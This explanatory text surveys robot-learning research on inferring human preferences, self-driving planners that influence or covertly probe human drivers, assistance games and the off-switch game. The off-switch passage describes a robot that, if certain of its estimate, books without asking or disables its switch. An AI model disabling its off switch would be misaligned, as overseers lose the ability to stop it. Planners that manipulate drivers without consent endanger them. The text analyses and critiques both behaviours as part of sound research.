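In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating pushes, the state of a room and answers to questions all as choices, instead of as separate problems with separate methods. A person could always have done something else, so the robot can infer what they gained by doing what they did. If the robot has a list of the options and an estimate of what each leads to, the noisily rational formula from the beginning applies unchanged.

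| Behaviour | Options | What an option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory |
| Answer to a preference query | The trajectories on the screen | The chosen trajectory |
| Push | Every possible push, including none | The bent path |
| State of a room | Every state the person could have left behind | The pasts that end in that state |
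| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Stopping or carrying on |

Treating behaviour as a choice lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. It also gives researchers a method for interpreting new kinds of behaviour. Facial expressions are harder to interpret this way. A person pushes a robot's arm to change its path but rarely frowns to change anything, so it isn't clear what the frown was chosen for. The Austin approach avoids this difficulty by learning from data what facial expressions indicate.

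The formula depends on the list of options, which the robot has to assume. Suppose a user always carries the mug around the laptop because their shoulder is too stiff to lift it over the screen. Because they have only one option, their path is no evidence of how they feel about the laptop. A robot that assumes they could have gone over it will count each trip as evidence of a preference. With the numbers from the desk example, it is 99.7% sure of that preference after five trips, and watching longer makes the error worse. If the robot instead wrongly assumed that an able user had no way over the laptop, it would learn nothing from the trips. In this example, at least, assuming too few options is safer than assuming too many.

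The same problem arises when nobody pushes the arm, because the formula treats not pushing as a choice too. Suppose people who mind the arm passing over the laptop push it 80% of the time when it does, and people who don't mind push it 10% of the time, for some other reason. If a user doesn't push, the odds that they don't mind rise by a factor of 4.5. But a user who was on the phone, or afraid of touching the machine, never really had the option of pushing. The push rule of Bajcsy and colleagues avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged when nobody touches the arm, but this also means the robot learns nothing from users who were watching and were satisfied.

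Combining feedback in this way also has a practical drawback. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that the robot needs prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind. Other methods don't need this information, but they have to run reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both requirements are inconvenient when somebody is holding the arm and waiting for it to respond. Spoken corrections, which a later section covers, give the robot another way to learn what a person meant by a push.

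### Did anyone agree to this?

The participants in both arm studies gave informed consent under a protocol that the university's ethics board had approved. In the study of learning one feature at a time, the researchers also told participants how each version of the robot would interpret their pushes. Outside a laboratory, people may not know that a robot is learning from them.

People routinely infer each other's preferences from faces and living rooms without asking permission, but a robot might also record what it sees and share the recording with a manufacturer, which a guest usually doesn't do. Cui and her co-authors describe facial reactions as information that a robot could use at no cost to the human. The human makes no extra effort, but a camera that watches their face all day intrudes on their privacy.

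How much of a problem this is depends on the signal. Someone who pushes a robot's arm at least knows they are dealing with the robot, and can stop. Someone has to put on a headset before it can measure their brain signals. But a camera can record a visitor who has never heard of the system, and the robot may then use the visitor's reactions to serve the owner. When a robot learns from the state of a room, nobody can agree in advance, because the behaviour took place before the robot arrived. The behaviour may not even have been the owner's. If a cleaner put the books in order, a robot that assumes only the owner acted in the room will attribute the preference to the owner.

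Asking for consent can also change the signal. A person who knows that the robot responds to frowns may start to frown on purpose. This gives them some control over the robot, but the feedback is no longer implicit, and a network trained on spontaneous reactions might misread it.

A robot could at least tell people what it has inferred before acting on it. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred preferences conflict with the instructions, the robot could ask Alice about the conflict. Answering would take some of the time that implicit feedback was meant to save, but she could correct the robot before it threw out the batteries.

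## Why did a self-driving car back up at a four-way stop?

A simulated car backed up at a four-way stop because it planned for a human driver's reaction in advance, whereas the robots in the previous section waited for people to react. Researchers had rewarded the car for the human driver crossing first, but they had not programmed it to reverse as a signal. Its model of the driver predicted that backing up would help.

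The manoeuvre comes from Sadigh's doctoral work at Berkeley with her advisers, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia, and with Dragan. Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other drivers were going and planned to stay out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued that this makes the cars defensive and hard to read. Waymo has reported an extreme case where one of its cars got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never fully stopped. The car treated this as a sign that they wanted the right of way, so it kept waiting. A human driver would probably have edged forward and expected the others to brake.

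### Planning through a model of the driver

To plan for a driver's reaction, the car needs a model of what the driver wants. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn one from driving recorded in a simulator. The driver's reward is based on weighted features such as speed and lane position, much as in the driving task for preference queries. It also includes a penalty for being near each other car, which shrinks with distance.

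The noisily rational formula divides by a sum over all the options, and there are infinitely many ways to steer and brake. The researchers therefore used a method by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun that considers only trajectories close to the recorded one. Near a peak, a reward function curves downwards roughly like a parabola. The exponential of that parabola is a bell curve, and the area under it, which a standard formula gives, replaces the sum. The method works as long as each recorded trajectory is better than small variations of it, even if the driver didn't find the best trajectory of all.

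The car then solves one maximisation inside another:

driver's response to a plan = the driver's actions that maximise R_driver(situation, car's plan, driver's actions)

car's choice = the plan that maximises R_car(situation, car's plan, driver's response to that plan)

To score one of its plans, the car has to compute the driver's best response to it. Doing this for every possible plan would take far too long, so the planner starts with one plan and improves it in small steps. For each step, it has to calculate how the driver's response would change if the car's plan changed slightly.

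Suppose a driver likes to travel at 10 metres per second but also likes to match the speed of the car in front. The driver's reward is −(h − 10)² − (h − c)², where h is the driver's speed and c is the car's. The best h lies halfway between 10 and c. If the car slows from 10 to 6, the driver slows to 8, which is half a metre per second for each one the car gives up. Real driving has no such simple solution, but the planner can still calculate the rate from the second derivatives of the driver's reward at its peak:

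rate = −(second derivative with respect to h and c) ÷ (second derivative with respect to h alone)

In the example, this is −2 ÷ −4 = 0.5. The car plans a few moments ahead in this way, carries out only the first step, then plans again from the new situation.

### A driver who knows the plan

In principle, the human driver is also trying to predict the car, so the two are playing a game in which neither knows exactly what the other wants. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives two reasons for not solving that game. No known method could solve it for continuous movements such as steering. It also describes people poorly, because they don't work out game-theoretic equilibria in everyday tasks.

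Sadigh simplified the interaction between the car and a human driver to a leader-follower game. The car chooses a plan first, and the driver makes the best response to it, as if the driver knew the plan in advance. She justified this by the short planning horizon, since a driver can often see what another car is about to do over the next second or two.

The assumption gives the car a lot of power over the modelled driver, who never bluffs or speeds up to punish the car. If the car plans to merge into a small gap, the driver assumes it will and brakes if that is the better option. Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well in adversarial situations, but argues that it is good enough for everyday driving.

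A poster on the work by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues shows how much a lane change depends on the car's model of the human driver. If the car treats the driver as a moving obstacle, it plans conservatively and merges behind, but if it models the driver's response, it merges ahead because it predicts that the driver will brake. A reward for getting somewhere quickly is enough to produce this behaviour, without any reward for influencing people.

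### Why backing up scored highest

The car's ordinary reward covered matters such as speed and avoiding collisions. For the four-way stop, the researchers added a term that rewarded the car for getting the human to cross first.

This example uses invented numbers to show how reversing can earn the car the most points. Suppose the car gets one extra point for each metre the driver moves into the intersection.

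| Car's plan | Ordinary reward | Driver's predicted progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across | 5 | 0 m | 5 |
| Wait | 2 | 4 m | 6 |
| Back up | 1 | 6 m | 7 |

The extra points make the car give up some of its own progress to increase the driver's. Otherwise it would drive across. The driver model may explain why reversing would help the driver more than waiting. The modelled driver is penalised for being close to other cars, and the area where this penalty applies moves back with the car, so the driver can cross with a smaller penalty.

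In the model, reversing works by making room, not by signalling. A signal works by changing what somebody believes, and the modelled driver already knows the car's plan. Quanta Magazine described the movement as a signal to human drivers, which is a fair description of how it looks from the other car. A real driver may well read it as "after you", and that may even be the main reason it works on people, but the planner's calculations did not include this. Sadigh and her co-authors wrote that such behaviour arises without hand-coded signalling and without any explicit model of communication.

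The researchers chose the goal of letting the human go first, and the optimiser found a movement that achieved it. This is still useful because an engineer writing rules for intersections might never think of reversing, and because the same planner produced different manoeuvres in other situations without new rules.

### Ten drivers at the wheel

The researchers also tested the planner with ten people, according to Sadigh's thesis. The participants all had at least two years of driving experience, and they used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car they saw from above on a screen. Each scenario compared a self-driving car that had the ordinary reward with one that was also rewarded for affecting the human driver in a particular way.

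On a highway, the added reward was higher when the human drove slower. The car merged in front of participants, who drove significantly slower than they did with the ordinary car. In another scenario, the researchers rewarded the car for getting the human to move left or right. It blocked two lanes, and participants moved significantly in whichever direction the researchers had chosen. At the intersection, significantly more participants crossed first when the car had the added reward.

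People did face this planner at an intersection, and it had the intended effect, measured by who crossed first. But with the ordinary reward, the car usually crossed before the participant, so the study compared a car that tended to go with one that tried to let the human go. It did not test a car that simply stopped and waited, which might have worked just as well, so it is still unclear whether reversing itself adds anything.

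Participants also did not behave exactly as the model predicted. On the highway, their speeds changed in the planned direction but did not match the simulated driver's. This is encouraging for the method because it shows that a rough model can be good enough to produce an effect. But the effects were large and simple, such as braking for a car that has just pulled in ahead, which most models of drivers would predict.

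### Nudging a driver to see what happens

The planner used a single learned reward function for every driver, although some drivers brake for a merging car and others don't. In the same year, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, let the car find out during the encounter what kind of driver it was dealing with. The car keeps a probability for each type of driver and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each thing the driver does. It also earns reward for becoming less uncertain:

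reward = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) + λ × ordinary driving reward

The uncertainty is the entropy of the car's probabilities, as in the information-gain method for choosing preference queries. The factor λ (lambda), which the researchers chose by experiment, sets how much weight ordinary driving gets, including avoiding collisions.

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the driver in the next lane being attentive or distracted. If the car stays in its own lane, both types of driver go straight on and it learns nothing. If it nudges towards the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 0.82 if they brake and falls to 0.11 if they don't. On average the nudge, which the driver doesn't know is a test, reduces the car's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.6 bits.

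This reward led the car to nudge into a human driver's lane, brake in front of a driver who was following it, and inch forward into an intersection. In simulation, a car that only watched sometimes misjudged whether drivers were attentive or distracted. The probing car's estimates were more accurate in every scenario.

The two types of driver were rather crude. To get a "distracted" driver, the researchers lowered the weight on avoiding collisions in the set they had learned from simulator driving. But somebody looking at a phone usually minds a collision as much as anyone else and just doesn't see it coming. The model also still assumes that the driver knows the car's plan, which is implausible for someone who isn't looking at the road. The predictions can still be right, because drivers will keep going at the same speed whether they don't mind a collision or don't see it coming.

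### What the probing study measured

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a similar simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In half the conditions, the researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions. In the other half, the participants played a game on a mobile phone while driving. Each participant met both the probing car and the passive one while attentive and while distracted, in a balanced order. Throughout each encounter, the researchers recorded the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive.

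The car's estimated probability that the driver was attentive, averaged over time, was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These are average probabilities, not success rates. Sadigh and colleagues reported them only to check that the two states differed, apparently pooling both kinds of car, so the averages don't show that probing helps.

The evidence that probing helps comes from a separate comparison. The probing car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive car did when drivers were attentive, and a lower one when they were distracted. Both differences were highly significant, but the paper shows them in graphs without separate averages, so their direction is clearer than their size. The very small p-values probably reflect the many readings taken from each drive more than the number of people. The eight participants were also all young adults,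 which is a narrow sample of drivers.

The drivers' movements support the explanation. When the car nudged in or braked, attentive participants stayed farther from it than distracted ones did. At the intersection, attentive participants tended to slow down and let the inching car through. The two groups drove much more alike around the passive car, so it had little to learn from.

The car also changed its behaviour as it learned. When the real people driving in the simulator were distracted, it moved back into its own lane after a nudge and braked less sharply in front of them. At the intersection, it stopped inching forward and even backed up to make space. It reversed because its ordinary reward penalised collisions and it had inferred that the driver wasn't looking. This time, nobody had rewarded the car for letting the human go first.

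A car can also probe by giving way. Sadigh describes a simulation in which the car had to infer whether a driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane. A passive car stayed level with the driver, and its estimate remained uncertain for some time. A probing car slowed down and shifted away, because only a driver who wanted to merge would then start moving over. The driver merged sooner than with the passive car, although the probing car had no reward for helping.

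Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) combined the two lines of work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* and reported that probing improved efficiency as well as the car's estimates. This answers one of the doubts the researchers raised in the 2016 paper, that knowing a driver's state is not the end goal.

The researchers' other doubts are harder to settle. The method needs a reward function for each type of driver, which may be difficult to get and may be wrong. It also assumes that the driver's state stays the same during the encounter. The researchers give the example of a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive because the car is probing them. Exploring safely was another open problem, and they had not tested whether people would accept being probed.

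### Is this manipulation?

A car that pulls in front of someone to make them brake uses that person's wish to avoid a crash. That person has not agreed to this, and in the probing study the main benefit was information for the car. If a human driver did this to a stranger to check whether they were paying attention, many people would call it rude and some would call it dangerous.

The obvious defence is that all drivers influence each other. A driver changing lanes on a busy road starts to move over and relies on the driver behind to make room. A car that never does this may wait a very long time, as Waymo's did. For this reason, Sadigh (2020) presents influence as a benefit in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. She argues that the industry usually overlooks it, and that cars that plan for their influence on other drivers can be more efficient and, in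 many settings, safer.

The defence works better for some of these manoeuvres than for others. A car that moves over because it is going to merge accurately shows other drivers what it is about to do. A car that inches into an intersection to test a driver's reaction may stop again once it has the result, so its movement is partly a bluff. Slowing a driver down purely because the reward function favours it has no counterpart in good driving, although the researchers used that reward only to show that the planner could affect a driver's behaviour.

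A planner installed in thousands of cars would also affect far more people than one pushy driver, and it would treat them all the same way. Sadigh's 2020 paper extends the idea to whole road networks, where autonomous cars could reduce congestion by taking longer routes, or prices could encourage their passengers to choose those routes. In traffic simulations, the average delay was four times as long in the worst outcome with selfish routing as in the best one with altruistic autonomous cars. This kind of influence may be easier to defend, because other drivers benefit and nobody has to brake.

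### Putting a price on inconvenience

Dragan co-wrote a response to the problem two years after the original papers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) observed that cars which plan using a model of the human driver were starting to become aggressive, cutting people off or inching forward to go first. It cited both 2016 studies as examples. Selfishness had not mattered much when cars always stayed out of the way, because a selfish car that could not influence other drivers was just cautious. Once planners got better at influencing people, designers had to specify in the reward function how much influence was acceptable.

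Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term. They worked with costs instead of rewards:

car's total cost = car's own cost + λ × inconvenience

inconvenience = driver's cost under the car's plan − driver's cost in an alternative world, or 0 if that is negative

Suppose the car's own cost is 4 if it cuts in front of a driver and 6 if it waits. Cutting in makes the driver brake, which raises the driver's cost from 2 to 5, an inconvenience of 3. With λ = 0.5, the total cost of cutting in is 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so the car cuts in. With λ = 1, the total is 7, so the car waits.

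The car gets no extra reward for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative world. Sun and colleagues based this on prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

In simulated lane changes, a more courteous car left a larger gap when it merged, and the driver behind braked less. When that driver was going a little faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. When turning left, a courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until an oncoming driver had passed, while a selfish one turned immediately and made the driver brake.

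Sun and colleagues measured inconvenience to a human driver against three alternative worlds: one where the autonomous car isn't there, one where it does whatever is best for the driver, and one where it carries on as before. In most of their scenarios the choice made no difference, but in one it decided who went first. A human driver wanted to turn right into the path of an autonomous car coming from the left. In the first two worlds the driver could have turned at once, so making them wait counted as an inconvenience and the car yielded. In the third, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car went first because doing so caused no extra inconvenience.

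Which of these definitions is right depends on what the driver was entitled to expect, so the formula cannot determine it. If the traffic rules give priority to the car going straight, the more generous definitions make that car yield to a driver who should be waiting, which might confuse the drivers behind it.

In another simulation, a car's lane was blocked, so it had to borrow the lane of an oncoming human driver. A selfish car pulled out and made the driver brake. A very courteous car, with another vehicle behind it, reversed to block that vehicle until the human had passed. Again, nobody had programmed the car to back up. The researchers had told it to be courteous only to the oncoming driver, and they concede that the manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads.

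Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive courteously. They took 153 lane changes that cameras had recorded on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, learned cost functions from 100 of them, and tested these on the other 53. With the courtesy term, the predicted trajectories were closer to what the drivers had done and left more space for the driver behind. Testing on held-out lane changes matters because an extra term always helps to fit the training data. But the result is also consistent with self-interest, since a driver may leave a large gap to avoid being hit from behind.

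This is the paper's only evidence from real traffic, and it concerns human drivers. Nobody drove alongside a courteous car or rated one. The researchers also say the right value of λ is hard to set. Learning it from people would make the car as courteous as human drivers are, which may not be how courteous we want it to be. Passengers may not want a car that drives as they do either, which a later section discusses.

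The courtesy term only partly answers the charge of manipulation. It adds a penalty for pushing people around but doesn't rule it out, and the car measures inconvenience with the same learned model of the driver that it uses to influence them. If drivers hate being tested by a machine and the model has no feature for that, the penalty won't include their annoyance.

### How do real drivers respond?

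The 2016 studies showed that a few people in a simple simulator braked, moved over or went first roughly as planned, but collected little data on how the interaction felt to them. Nine years later, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), from Delft University of Technology, reviewed how researchers test cars that use a model of human drivers to plan. Their paper, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, found that such data were still often missing. Many studies replace the human with a program. Some of these programs replay recorded human driving and so can't react to the car. Others follow a simple model such as reward maximisation, which is known to misrepresent how people drive.

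Studies with real people are becoming more common but often provide limited data. Scarì and colleagues list one with 20 participants that described how the encounters unfolded in only a few cases. One of the most thorough studies looked at intersections and had 24 participants, who rated safety and comfort while the researchers recorded their brain activity, but each person met the automated car only three times.

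They also criticise the work of Sadigh and her co-authors, which they call one of the most influential controllers of its kind, for relying mostly on visual inspection of averaged trajectories. The criticism is slightly harsh, since the probing study did test the car's estimates statistically. But their complaint is that hardly anyone had asked what the drivers made of the car, and those estimates only show how well it modelled them.

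The Delft researchers therefore tested this controller in a highway merge with people in a driving simulator, using encounters between two human drivers as the baseline. They measured whether the merge succeeded, how safe participants felt, how hard they had to work, and how aggressive or predictable the other vehicle seemed. They report that combining these measures revealed critical differences in how drivers experienced the encounters. A count of successful merges would not show whether the other driver was left tense or annoyed.

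Evidence from real roads is scarcer. Scarì and colleagues cite work by Brown and others, who studied public video recordings of drivers reacting to an automated vehicle. Unlike simulator studies, these recordings show what people do when they risk a real crash. But they cover individual incidents, so they can't show how often something happens, and they don't capture what the driver was thinking. Company reports and lawsuits have the same weakness. In 2018 a motorcyclist filed a claim against General Motors after a collision with one of its Cruise test cars, alleging that it had swerved into his path. The case illustrates the danger of two road users misjudging each other, but it doesn't show whether a better model of the motorcyclist would have prevented the collision.

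Other studies use cars that only appear to be automated, with a hidden human driver, or simulated cars that follow a fixed script. These studies can show how people behave when they believe they are facing a machine, but they don't expose people to a planner that predicts their next move and chooses its own accordingly.

The 2016 study also doesn't show how drivers would behave after repeated encounters with the car. Its participants had little time to work out what the car was doing, but commuters might meet the same planner every day. The probing car backed off when it inferred that a driver was distracted. Anyone who noticed this would have a reason to look at their phone, or pretend to, whenever they wanted to go first.

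## Can a robot help before it knows what the person wants?

A kitchen robot can toast bread before it knows whether somebody is making soup or salad, if both recipes need toast. It can also ask, or wait for a clue, such as the person reaching for the spinach. A robot helping in a kitchen often has to act while the goal is still uncertain. The designers of the cars at the intersection had already chosen what the cars should achieve, although the cars still had to infer how a driver would react.

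### One reward function, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this situation as a game for two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions open to the person and the robot
- the probability of each next state, given what both of them do
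- a set of possible reward functions, with a starting probability for each
- a discount that makes later rewards count for less

At the start, one of the reward functions is picked at random, and only the person sees which. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, calculated with the person's reward function.

The paper describes two flaws in the simpler plan of learning a reward function first and acting on it afterwards. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn that coffee is good and try to get some for itself. An easy fix is to make the person's reward the robot's permanent objective, so that it brings them the coffee instead. The second flaw is harder to fix. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as if no robot were there, and someone who simply makes coffee as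 efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

Learning first and acting afterwards is a special case of the game in which the person teaches the robot and the robot then works alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once it works alone, the robot should act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, because it will learn nothing more. In the full game, waiting or asking can lead to more reward than acting on the average immediately, as in Russell's answer to the averaging objection. The robot asks when it expects the answer to raise the person's reward by more than asking reduces it, so nobody has to program a rule for when to ask.

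The game also gives the person a reason to act differently than she would alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she were acting alone she would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, while a demonstrator who ignores the robot does so only at exactly 0.50.

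The researchers then simulated a robot learning to move around a grid with several areas of high reward. An ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A demonstrator that chose its path to teach the robot visited more of the areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward through its remaining errors when it learned from the second demonstrator. Both demonstrators were programs, and people may not teach as well.

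### Soup or salad?

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues worked out how a robot should interpret a person who is trying to be understood. In their simulated kitchen, soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and spinach. Both need toast, and only the robot can toast bread or purée tomatoes.

In one scenario the person wants soup, but the robot at first believes she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not infer from this that she wants soup, because it assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe. The new robot takes into account that she knows it is unsure. If she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear, so her waiting suggests that she wants soup.

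The calculation uses the noisily rational model, except that the value of each action also depends on how it will change the robot's beliefs. This is circular, because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions she would choose. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the end of the task. The table gives the chance of cooking the right meal when there are four recipes.

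| Person's reliability (β) | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Person teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

No people took part, and the two columns differ in the person's behaviour as well as the robot's. The result shows how much a pair can gain when both adapt to each other, but not how well the robot would do with someone who cooks without thinking about the robot.

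The person and the robot may also fail to settle on the same code. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the red button could just as consistently mean the blue object, as long as both players expected it. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, but the equations don't favour it. The underlying difficulty, described in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), is that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's entire strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

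### Should the robot let her cancel?

Letting a person veto a robot's plan can be better than having the robot act at once, even when the plan is probably good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options: act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off.

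In Russell's textbook example, a hotel booking is worth between −40 and +60 to the person, and the robot considers every value in this range equally likely. Not booking is worth 0.

- If the robot books at once, the average value is (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 10.
- If it lets her decide and she knows her own mind, there is a 60% chance that she accepts, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. She refuses the rest. The average value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

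The difference of 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents. If interrupting her lowers the value by more than 8, the robot should book without asking. Asking helps only if the robot's estimates include a chance of harm. If they ranged from 10 to 60, the robot would still be quite uncertain, but she would accept every booking, so asking would gain nothing.

People also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the booking's value, letting her decide is worth 18 − 26e. Once she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, the robot does better to ignore her. Mistakes do less harm if she mostly makes them when little is at stake, as the noisily rational model assumes. With β = 0.1, she accepts a booking worth −1 almost half the time but one worth −30 only about 5% of the time. She is wrong in about 14% of cases overall, and letting her decide is worth 16.5.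 With the same overall error rate but mistakes equally likely at every value, it would be worth 14.4.

Suppose the robot is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10. Asking can't improve on that, and if there is a 5% chance that she refuses by mistake, asking is worth only 9.5. The robot therefore books without asking. In the off-switch version, it disables the switch. That would be reasonable if the robot were right, but if it is certain and wrong, nobody can stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves for several models of human error that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the 31% limit shows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

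A robot is sometimes right to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible about what the person wants, because it then can't tell good actions from bad ones. In their simulations, the loss from added uncertainty grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

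Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision, a limitation they acknowledge. A robot that could find out some other way might disable the switch first, gather the information and then decide for itself. The analysis covers a single decision, and nobody tested it on people or machines.

### Correcting a pilot

In shared control, a person steers and a robot corrects the steering. Most earlier systems inferred the person's goal from a list of candidates and then helped them reach it. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained a copilot without a list of goals, a model of the user or a model of how the vehicle moves.

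Their main test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The player can see the flags, but the copilot can't and isn't told where they are. It receives the lander's position, speed and tilt, along with the player's command, and estimates how much reward each of six possible actions will lead to. In training, it learns from a general penalty for speed and tilt, and from a reward or penalty at the end of each flight, depending on whether the landing succeeded.

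The copilot keeps every action that is good enough and picks the one closest to the player's command. If it always took the action with the highest estimated value, the player would have no control. In the human study, an action was good enough if its estimated value lay at least 40% of the way from that of the worst action to that of the best. A poor command that met this threshold went through unchanged.

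One simulated pilot was skilled but slow to change its commands. Alone, it landed successfully in 15% of flights and crashed in 75%. With the copilot, it succeeded in 29% and crashed in 19%. The copilot alone succeeded in only 3%, because it could keep the lander stable but had no way to find the flags.

Twelve people then flew 30 times with the copilot and 30 times without it. All of them succeeded more often and crashed less often with its help, and both differences were highly significant. People flying with the copilot succeeded more often than the copilot did alone, but they also crashed more often. Some participants found the copilot inconsistent and too quick to stabilise the lander when they wanted to descend.

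The researchers repeated the test with four people and a real quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers. Each person had to land it on a pad with its camera facing an object such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. People rarely reached the pad alone but consistently reached it with help. However, this copilot carried out every command the person gave and took over completely when they pressed nothing. Participants mostly turned the camera first and then let the copilot fly. This division of labour is useful, but it is closer to taking turns than to a copilot correcting a pilot. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from these four participants mainly anecdotal.

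Neither human study compared the copilot with one that infers goals explicitly. In simulation, inferring the goal with Bayes' theorem worked better when the researchers supplied the possible goals and a roughly correct model of the pilot.

### Two directions on a joystick

For people who use a robot arm because of a disability, the controls can be as much of an obstacle as the robot's uncertainty. A joystick moves along only two axes, so users of standard systems have to switch between modes. For example, one mode might move the hand horizontally and another might raise or turn it.

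*Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learns more useful controls from demonstrations. A program compresses the demonstrated movements into one or two numbers, called latent actions, and learns to turn those numbers back into movements of the whole arm. The same number can produce different movements depending on where the arm is, so pushing the joystick one way might move the hand towards a cup at first, then tip the cup once the hand is holding it over a bowl.

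The researchers set three requirements. The user must be able to reach the positions a task needs, the same push must have a similar effect in nearby positions, and a bigger push must produce a bigger movement. In two user studies with a physical robot arm, participants did eating and cooking tasks more efficiently with this method than with the baselines, which included mode switching and existing forms of shared control. They also found the tasks easier.

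With these controls, the robot doesn't need to know which cup the person wants, because the person is still steering. But the controls only allow movements like those in the demonstrations, so a user who wants to wave at a visitor may be unable to do it with the joystick.

*Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) combined the learned controls with assistance that helps the user reach a goal and stay there. The robot also learned which movement each person expects from each joystick direction. Two disabled adults who use assistive devices every day tried the system. Two people are too few to establish how well it works in general, but unlike most participants in this field, they belong to the group the arm is for.

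### Opening doors without asking where she is going

A robot can also help by giving a person more options, without inferring any goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measures options by empowerment, roughly the logarithm of the number of different states a person could reach within a certain number of steps. If she can reach four places, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot opens a door to four more, her empowerment rises to 3 bits. A door too small for her adds nothing, and neither does a second door to a room she can already reach.

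The robot adds this measure to its ordinary reward:

reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets how much weight options get. In a simulated grid, heavy blocks trapped a program standing in for a person, and the robot could move the blocks. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition. The step counts in the table include only trials in which the simulated person reached the goal.

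| Robot's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.4 steps | 100%, 2.6 steps |
| Infers goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.5 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers goal, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.4 steps | 50%, 2.3 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.2 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Increases a quick estimate of empowerment | 99%, 8.8 steps | 100%, 6.7 steps |

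A robot that inferred a goal failed when it put a block on top of the person's real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so neither moved again. The empowerment method did not get stuck like this, but it took longer because it cleared paths the person didn't need.

Computing empowerment exactly takes too long for a robot working with a person in real time. Du and colleagues therefore estimated it by simulating random actions from the current state and measuring how widely the final states varied. They used this estimate to train a copilot for Lunar Lander and report that the copilot significantly raised real users' success rate. It learned to steady the lander, because a steady lander can still go in many directions.

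*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) introduces a method that scales better. A neural network learns to predict future states, both with and without the person's latest action as an input. The robot receives more reward when including the action changes the prediction more, because the person then has more influence over what happens. In simulation, the method outperformed AvE on harder grids, and the researchers also tested it on Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

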